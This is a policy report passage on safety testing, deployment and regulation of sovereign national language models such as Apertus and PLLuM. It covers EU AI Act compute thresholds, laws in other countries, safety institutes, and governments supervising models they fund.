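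### Fixing a model after release

The operator of a closed service can change its safeguards for every user at once. If a Swahili jailbreak starts to circulate, the operator can block it the same day. The developers of an open model can only publish a better version, which users may not install.

The Swiss AI Initiative plans at least two releases a year and strongly advises users to download new weights every six months. The main purpose is to honour requests to delete personal data, but these updates could also deliver safety improvements. The developers say, in connection with personal data, that the model currently comes without an output filter, and their information page lists no guard model for harmful content. They can announce updates through the email addresses they collect, but they may not reach many users of derivative models, and users don't have to install the updates.

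Closed services are much harder to check. A researcher sees only the answers and can't easily tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. The company can also change either one after the test, so a good result in Thai may no longer hold a few months later. The operator of a sovereign service could add political restrictions in the same way.

Running an open model on a managed service avoids some of these problems, because the operator can update the safety filter quickly and researchers can inspect the model's weights. But the operator would also have to publish the filter and the model's hidden instructions. Otherwise, outsiders could check only part of the system the public uses.

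### Who runs these models

Apertus has the best-documented users. Ibrahim reports over four million downloads and at least 70 deployments outside the project, though downloads are a weak measure of actual use. According to the announcement of Apertus 1.0, Switzerland's largest telecommunications company, Swisscom, was among the first to offer the model, which it made available to its business customers. The non-academic users named in the announcement of Apertus 1.5 include the canton of Ticino, which uses it to translate sensitive documents, and the Basel news outlet Bajour, which uses it to prepare a newsletter and search parliamentary transcripts.

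None of these accounts describes a guard model, but the operators may still have safeguards, since a canton has little reason to announce its filters. Some of these uses also need few refusals. Ticino's migration office, for example, may have to translate descriptions of violence, and a refusal to translate them would be a failure.

A public chatbot is different, because strangers can ask it anything. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) introduces the official international service for Apertus, where people can talk to the smaller model without logging in. The Swiss team leaves guardrails to operators, so this service is the obvious place for them. The announcement describes the new features in some detail but mentions no added safeguards, so it is unclear whether the service has any or which languages they cover.

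Operators seem to test models mainly for accuracy, though only one, Liip, has described its tests. Liip tried Apertus in ZüriCityGPT, which answers questions about Zurich. Liip's most important criterion was whether the available sources supported every part of an answer. Apertus 1.5 still lagged behind commercial models on this criterion, and Liip hasn't used it for clients. One wrong answer about the city's population was partly due to the search software, which had picked an outdated source. Such tests can catch bad information about local services, but they won't show how the model responds to a request for help with fraud.

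Official guidance increasingly covers the range of organisations involved. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) first addressed only the companies that provide models, and later added those that adapt them, host them or build applications on them. For Apertus, these could be the Swiss team, AI Singapore, Public AI and Liip. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, advises application developers to add a moderation layer even to models with safety training. It warns that generic filters may not suit local conditions, and gives LionGuard as an example of a local filter.

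PLLuM's consortium did more of this work itself. Besides Guard, Kocoń and colleagues describe a prototype assistant for public services that answers from verified sources, so the people who trained the model also had to consider what would happen when citizens used it. A smaller project may not be able to build all of that, but it could publish its test prompts in the national language so that each operator doesn't have to start from scratch.

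## Which laws and public bodies oversee sovereign models?

The European Union's AI Act applies to many sovereign models that people in the EU can download, including the Swiss model. The Act requires their developers to publish information about the training data, but it doesn't require safety tests in each language a model supports. The strictest duties in the EU, South Korea and some US states start at levels of computing power or revenue that few sovereign projects reach. Singapore, India and Saudi Arabia rely mainly on voluntary guidance.

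### What the EU asks of developers

The AI Act places its duties for language models on the provider, which is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and offers it on the EU market under its own name. The annotated legal text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2* shows that this definition covers public authorities and free models, so a ministry or a university consortium is in much the same position as a company.

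The rules apply to general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rough test, under which a model normally qualifies if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. That amount of computation is typical of a model with a billion parameters and a large training set, and most national models are bigger.

The duties depend on how the provider releases the model and on whether the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models.

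| Duty | Ordinary model | Free and open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document training, testing and evaluation results for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
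| Assess risks, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

For ordinary models, only the first duty has much to do with safety testing, and open-source providers are exempt from it, presumably because outsiders can examine an open model themselves. But perhaps nobody has run those tests in Welsh or Romansh. A company with a closed national model has to document its tests, but the legal text in the European Commission's *Article 53* doesn't specify any languages, so results in English might be enough.

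The exemption covers fewer models than the everyday meaning of "open" suggests. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the licence can't forbid commercial use or limit the number of users. Meta's Llama 3 licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so Llama 3 probably doesn't qualify, and neither would a national model under the same licence.

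The provider also can't make money from access, and collecting personal data can count as payment unless it serves only non-commercial security purposes. The Swiss team asks people for an email address and username before they download Apertus 1.5, so on a strict reading the team could lose the exemption.

Models that developers build and use solely for scientific research are outside the Act, and so is research on any model before its release. A university that studies a Hausa model in its own laboratory therefore has no duties under the Act. Once it lets anyone download the model for any purpose, it becomes hard to argue that the model is solely for research. Calling a model a research preview, as SCB 10X does with Typhoon-S, probably wouldn't be enough to exempt it.

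### Apertus and the 10^25 line

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token. For the larger Apertus 1.0, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

Hernández-Cano and colleagues instead counted the operations in each part of the network and got 6.74 × 10^24, or 67 percent of the threshold. The Commission's guidelines accept estimates within 30 percent of the true figure. A figure 30 percent higher would be 8.8 × 10^24, which is still below the threshold.

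The Swiss figure covers only pretraining, whereas the legal total also includes later training and the computing power used to generate synthetic data. These would have to add almost 50% to the Swiss figure to reach the threshold, which is very unlikely for a few million post-training examples. Apertus 1.0 is therefore a general-purpose model without presumed systemic risk. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold if it matches the most advanced models, but Apertus is far from doing so.

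Compute is counted cumulatively, so later versions can add less before reaching the threshold. By the same rule of thumb, a model of this size reaches it at about 24 trillion tokens. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists 17 trillion tokens of text for Apertus 1.5 but gives no compute figure. If that is the total for both versions, the text alone accounts for 7.1 × 10^24 operations, and images and audio add more.

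Switzerland isn't in the EU, but the Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, including by offering it for download. The Swiss team evidently accepts this, since its summary follows the Commission's template and gives 14 July 2026 as the date Apertus 1.5 entered the EU market. The team left the field for an EU representative blank, which is allowed as long as the open-source exemption applies.

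### Adapting a foreign model

Many national teams start from someone else's model. The Carnegie Endowment counted 35 language models for Southeast Asia between 2020 and 2024 and found that most developers had fine-tuned an existing one. Under the Commission's guidelines, a team that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third as much computing power as training the original took, and its duties then cover only the modification.

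Few adaptations involve enough training to approach the threshold. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so a team adapting it would have to train it on roughly 5 trillion more to reach the threshold. The developers of ThaiLLM-8B trained their Qwen model on an additional 64 billion tokens of Thai, which is about 1 percent of 5 trillion.

The rule spares small teams a lot of paperwork, but computing power is a poor measure of how an adaptation affects safety. Training on a few thousand harmless examples can badly weaken a model's refusals, yet it uses far too little computing power to make anyone a provider. The company that built the original model keeps its duties, but it doesn't have to check how a team in another country later changed the refusals.

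Some teams do more than the rule seems to require. The Polish Ministry of Digital Affairs names itself as the provider in its summary for the newest Polish models, *Wzór publicznego streszczenia treści treningowych dla modeli AI ogólnego przeznaczenia* (2026). Yet it describes the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, as an adaptation of an existing base model.

### Enforcement since August 2026

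Providers' duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025, such as the first PLLuM models, have until August 2027 to comply.

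The maximum fine of €15 million could far exceed a public project's funding. PLLuM, for example, received €3.4 million from the Polish ministry, according to the OECD. The Commission is unlikely to fine a university consortium close to the maximum, but its power to evaluate a model could matter more. Officials could use that power to test refusals in Polish or Latvian, although they are not required to.

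So far, public and open projects have done well at documenting their training data. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had found 80 training-data summaries by December 2026 and judged that another 46 models should have had one. For transparency, it gave Apertus 1.0 an A and the Polish 12-billion-parameter base model a B+, compared with a C+ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a C for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The December list gives Apertus 1.5 a B+.

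The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice that providers can sign to show that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists several European companies that build national or regional models as signatories, including Mistral, Aleph Alpha, Almawave and LINAGORA. Neither the Swiss project nor the Polish ministry is on the list. Signing wouldn't commit them to safety tests, because the Code's safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

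The Act's rules on how organisations use AI could do more for people who rely on a model. They set separate requirements for high-risk uses, which include some decisions about education, jobs, migration and access to essential services. A chatbot that only explains how to apply for a benefit may not count as high-risk. Under Article 10, the data for training and testing a high-risk system must suit the geographical and contextual setting where people will use it. This is probably the closest the Act comes to requiring tests in the local language. But the EU has postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

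### Thresholds and guidance elsewhere

| Place | Main rule or guidance | Who has safety duties | Would a project like Apertus have them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | No |
| California | SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | No |
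| South Korea | AI Basic Act, since January 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models, from 10^26 operations, and operators of high-impact systems | Only for high-impact uses |
| Singapore | Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary | No |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines, 2025 | Nobody under the guidelines themselves | No |
| Saudi Arabia | National AI ethics principles and generative AI guidelines | Nobody under the guidance itself | No |

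None of these requires a safety test in every language a model serves.

American lawmakers used revenue thresholds to spare start-ups and focus on the few companies that can afford to build the most powerful models. The thresholds also exempt public projects, since a ministry that gives its model away earns nothing from it. SK Telecom and Naver each take in far more than $500 million a year, so revenue doesn't exempt them. Their models probably fall outside these laws because they used too little computing power. For comparison, Apertus 1.0 used about a fifteenth of the laws' threshold of 10^26 operations.

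The American laws may still help indirectly, because national teams build on models from companies like Meta, Google and NVIDIA, which are large enough to be covered. But the safety plans these laws require concern catastrophic risks, so a team in Cardiff won't learn from them whether a model refuses properly in Welsh.

Some duties in South Korea's law apply even to AI systems below its compute threshold. Providers of generative AI must tell users they are dealing with AI, and operators of high-impact systems in areas such as health care must manage risks and protect users. The law's definition of an AI business includes state bodies, so public projects aren't automatically exempt. The maximum administrative fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

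Singapore and India have chosen not to pass a general AI law for now, though other laws, such as those on fraud or personal data, still apply. Both countries encourage testing for local conditions, and India's guidelines call for country-specific risk assessments. Vietnam passed an AI law in December 2025. Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia’s AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models* describes the law as emphasizing sovereignty over data, infrastructure and models, which is a different aim from protecting a model's users.

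### Safety institutes, funders and promises

National AI safety institutes have more of the relevant skills than most regulators. The institutes in Britain, South Korea and Singapore are official bodies that test models and develop testing methods, while India's is a network of research centres. Staff at the Korean institute helped write two of the tests described earlier. But these institutes generally can't force developers to submit models or block a model's release. Britain's institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, concentrates on national security and crime, so it is unlikely to prioritise testing whether models refuse harmful requests in Welsh.

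The international network of AI safety institutes started in 2024 with ten members, including Kenya, Japan and the EU. Its joint tests in ten languages showed that governments can share the work of testing models. But the network has no power over developers, and many countries with sovereign models, including Switzerland, India and Saudi Arabia, have no seat of their own. The EU's AI Office is unusual among members because it also enforces the law.

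Voluntary promises reach even fewer sovereign projects. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish a framework setting out which severe risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do about them. The developers of Apertus, PLLuM, SEA-LION, Typhoon-S and Jupiter-N are not among the signatories. These companies, which build national models or fit the broad definition of a sovereign developer, did sign:

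| Signatory | Country | Framework published by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Naver | South Korea | Yes |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | Yes |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | None in METR's list |
| Mistral | France | None in METR's list |

The last column follows a list of published frameworks kept by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. Mistral has since signed the EU code, which gives it another reason to write a framework. The commitments deal with severe risks such as help with weapons of mass destruction, so a company could keep all of them without testing whether its chatbot gives safe medical advice in Arabic dialects.

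Funders are in a better position to demand such tests. They deal with a project before it releases anything, they can withhold money, and they can act whether or not a model meets a compute threshold. In 2022, Spain set aside €1 billion over five years for language technology, Kayser-Bril reports, while Lithuania is spending almost €10 million. A ministry could make the last payment depend on published rates of harmful answers and over-refusal in every language the project promises to serve.

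A funding condition that requires a basic test would be cheap to meet, since the test needs only a few thousand answers and some fluent reviewers. But funders want their projects to succeed, and an official who has announced a national model may be reluctant to publish a bad result, so someone other than the funder should run the test.

### How serious is the gap?

There are good reasons for lighter rules. The thresholds are meant to cover the models most likely to help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid, and a small Thai model adds little to those dangers. Filling out forms also takes time that a two-person team could spend checking translations. Heavy duties could leave small languages without a local model, so their speakers would depend on foreign ones that nobody has tested in their language either.

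But weak models can do harm too, for instance by telling a migrant the wrong deadline. Someone who uses a commercial chatbot in English can usually switch to another. A Romansh or Tamil speaker whose local office answers questions through one national model may have no alternative in their language, regardless of how many operations were used to train the model.

Both arguments seem right, which suggests that the duty to test should depend mainly on how an organisation uses a model and only partly on how powerful the model is. A research team that publishes an experimental model could simply state which languages it hasn't tested. A public body that wants to offer the same model to citizens should have to test it in each language it offers, or pay someone to do so. The EU's high-risk rules take this approach for some services, but they come late and probably don't cover most information chatbots.

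### When a government supervises its own model

Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs paid for PLLuM. It also supervises the project and owns the results, as the National Information Processing Institute, a consortium member, explains in *PLLuM: a model co-created by OPI PIB ready for action*. The same ministry drafted the country's AI law, according to TVP Info, the public broadcaster's news service. Polskie Radio has reported plans to use PLLuM in mObywatel, the government's app for citizens.

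The public body that supports a national model often also helps write or enforce the rules for AI. South Korea's science ministry runs the competition to build a national model and is also in charge of the AI Basic Act. One entrant, SK Telecom's A.X-K1, gave harmful answers to most of the Korean attacks in the test by Choi and colleagues. In Singapore, the Infocomm Media Development Authority helped launch the national language-model programme and helped write the governance framework. The Saudi Data and AI Authority first developed ALLaM, and it also issues the country's AI guidelines and enforces its data protection law.

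Having the same ministry build and oversee a model has some advantages. Officials who have built a model understand it better than most inspectors, and the ministry can order a fix without going to court. Governments also run hospitals and railways while setting safety rules for them, but many countries have learned to give inspections and accident investigations in those fields to a separate body, because a ministry has an incentive to play down its own failures.

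Governments can act quickly against a foreign company's model. In early 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines banned xAI's Grok within weeks because it let users create sexualised images of women and children without consent. They lifted the bans after xAI restricted the feature. Indonesia's government is expected to become a major customer of Sahabat-AI, a domestic model, for a citizen-services platform. A government would find it much harder to switch off a service that it had promoted and that its own offices relied on.

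Poland's law sets up a Commission for the Development and Security of Artificial Intelligence with some distance from the government. The commission will supervise AI systems, take complaints from citizens and inspect institutions that use AI. Under amendments that the Polish Senate (2026) passed in June, the lower house of parliament chooses the chair and the Senate can refuse consent. The law began to apply in August 2026, but Digital Policy Alert's *Act on Artificial Intelligence Systems becomes applicable* (2026) notes that the provisions on inspections and penalties start later.

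A recent change to EU law may move oversight of the most sensitive case from Polish authorities to the EU. Since 27 July 2026, the EU's AI Office has had sole responsibility for systems whose provider also made the underlying model (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). If the ministry is the provider of both PLLuM and an assistant in mObywatel, the AI Office would apparently supervise that assistant. Its officials in Brussels have no stake in the project's success, but they are further from the assistant's users and may have few colleagues who can judge an answer in Polish, let alone in Kashubian, a minority language of northern Poland.

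Who supervises a sovereign model matters especially to minorities. Kayser-Bril describes fears that a language model fluent in Romani could help the authorities eavesdrop on Roma people, even though no government funded that model. People with such fears are unlikely to report a chatbot's harmful answer to the ministry that runs it, but they might report it to an independent body, especially one that employs speakers of their language and publishes its findings.
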